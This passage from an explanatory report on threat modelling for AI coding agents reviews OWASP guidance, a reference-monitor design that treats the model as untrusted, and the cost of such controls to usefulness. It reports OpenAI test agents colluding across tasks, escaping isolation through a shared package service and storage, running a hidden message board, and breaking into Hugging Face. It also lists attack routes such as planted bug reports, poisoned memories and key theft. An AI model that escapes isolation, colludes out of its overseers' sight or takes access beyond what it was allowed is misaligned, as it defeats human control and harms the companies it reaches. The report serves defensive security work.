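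Collusion matters only if the company runs several agents, or several copies of one. OWASP (2025) named a known example for most of its first six agentic categories but none for forged messages between agents. The strongest evidence of collusion comes from OpenAI's tests, where agents on separate tasks found ways to cooperate under conditions most companies wouldn't reproduce. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. A company that adds a second agent to review the first one's work should still check what storage the two share.

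### Treating the model as untrusted

The leaders of OWASP's 2026 list advise teams to build the rest of the system so that nothing critical breaks when someone fools the model, rather than keep trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Infosecurity Magazine adds that OWASP wants limits on what the model may do and where its output may go.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* develops this into a design that treats an agent's model the way an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system doesn't trust a program, so it checks each request to open a file or use the network against its rules. Similarly, the model can propose any action, and a separate program called a reference monitor allows or rejects it according to a written policy. Security then depends on the policy, the monitor, the operating system and the mechanisms that isolate the agent, which together form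 the trusted computing base. The design assumes nothing about the model, which may have a hidden backdoor or cheat on its task.

Suppose the policy lets the example agent use its cloud key only with the company's cloud provider. A planted bug report, a false memory, a poisoned model or the agent's own bad judgment could each lead the agent to try to send the key somewhere else. These are separate rows in the table, but all four end in the same forbidden request, which the monitor can reject whatever the cause. A team that had overlooked one of the four would still have a defense against it.

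The team still has to predict which actions would be harmful. This is usually easier than predicting entry points, because a company knows its own assets better than it knows attackers' plans.

The design has three gaps that matter for a coding agent. First, the monitor has to cover the programs the agent installs as well as the agent's own requests, since malware like that found in LiteLLM searches for keys without going through the model. Second, the software that enforces the rules can become an entry point. Attackers got into other companies by compromising Trivy, a security tool. Third, some harmful actions look exactly like the agent's job. If planted text persuades the agent to weaken a login check, the policy allows it as an ordinary code change, so someone still has to review the code. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy expresses what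 its owner wanted.

### How good is the evidence for this design?

By the researchers' count, information reached a place it shouldn't have in all eleven attacks, and an agent had more permissions than it needed in at least six. This supports the two main controls they propose, limiting where data can go and limiting access.

Researchers carried out the attacks that the paper calls "real-world". Ten of the eleven come from researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, which the paper also lists among its affiliations. Almost all begin with planted text, so they don't test the claim that the design would also contain a poisoned model.

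OpenAI's incident is a harder test because the agents escaped from the kind of isolation the researchers recommend. The researchers answer that OpenAI hadn't applied the principles completely. It blocked direct internet connections but let the package service make requests for the agents, and it gave supposedly separate agents a shared place to write. This explains what happened, but anyone could describe any escape afterward as incomplete enforcement. In practice, the principles' usefulness depends on whether a company can enforce them completely around large, general-purpose services, which the researchers agree is difficult.

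The researchers accept that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the other defenses, as OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests. They object only to making the model's good behavior the last line of defense.

### What it costs in usefulness

A coding agent's permissions are harder to list in advance than a phone app's. The app does a fixed set of tasks, but a developer might ask the agent to fix a bug today and move a database tomorrow. A policy broad enough for both tasks would give the agent more access than it needs to fix the bug, and a policy strict enough for the bug fix would block the database move.

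The company also can't forbid the agent to follow instructions from outside. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a tool's documentation, which has to influence the agent because the agent learns how to use the tool from it.

Information flow control, which tracks where data came from, is even more restrictive. It labels each piece of data and forbids data with certain labels from reaching certain places. A model mixes everything it reads, so the only safe assumption today is that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. Once the example agent has read a customer's bug report, everything it writes counts as influenced by a stranger. A strict rule would then stop the agent from doing its task, which was to put the corrected program on the test server.

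A person can approve exceptions, but people who see too many requests may approve them without reading them or turn the requests off. The agencies suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against the policy, but the researchers warn that an attacker can manipulate a second model too. The suggestion is compatible with the warning if the second agent can only add refusals and cannot override fixed rules.

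Larry Maccherone of Lumenize told ReversingLabs that the industry would misread OWASP's advice as a call for more approval steps. An agent's behavior is new each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it beforehand. Maccherone would rather invest in noticing failures quickly and adapting. This is a good argument for monitoring, but noticing a failure quickly doesn't recover a key that an attacker has already copied.

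The agencies are the most willing to limit what agents do, advising organizations to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this would rule out the example agent, which holds a cloud key and changes software that customers will run. A company that uses it anyway is accepting a risk that the agencies advise against, and should state that openly in its threat model.

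### When to revise the threat model

Leath and Huang list changes that can make a threat model out of date without anyone noticing, such as a new tool, a rewritten system prompt, an added plug-in or a different memory store. They run their scanner on every proposed code change and show the developer only the threats that the change introduces. Scanning code catches changes in the company's own code, but it won't detect new attacker behavior.

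The agencies recommend updating risk models as malicious trends emerge. In the example, a confirmed theft through a coding agent's memory would take memory tampering off the watch list. A supplier's compromise should prompt a review of every key the supplier could have reached, because Cline and Aqua Security each missed a key.

The company also has reason to revise its threat model when the agent gets a more capable model, even if nothing else changes. After the intrusions, Anthropic concluded that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even in an environment without sensitive data, such as a hacking test that may look low-risk because all its targets are fictional. It also concluded that its threat modeling has to change as models improve.

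The first warning signs may appear at the company running the agents. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The people who responded to the package service's outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
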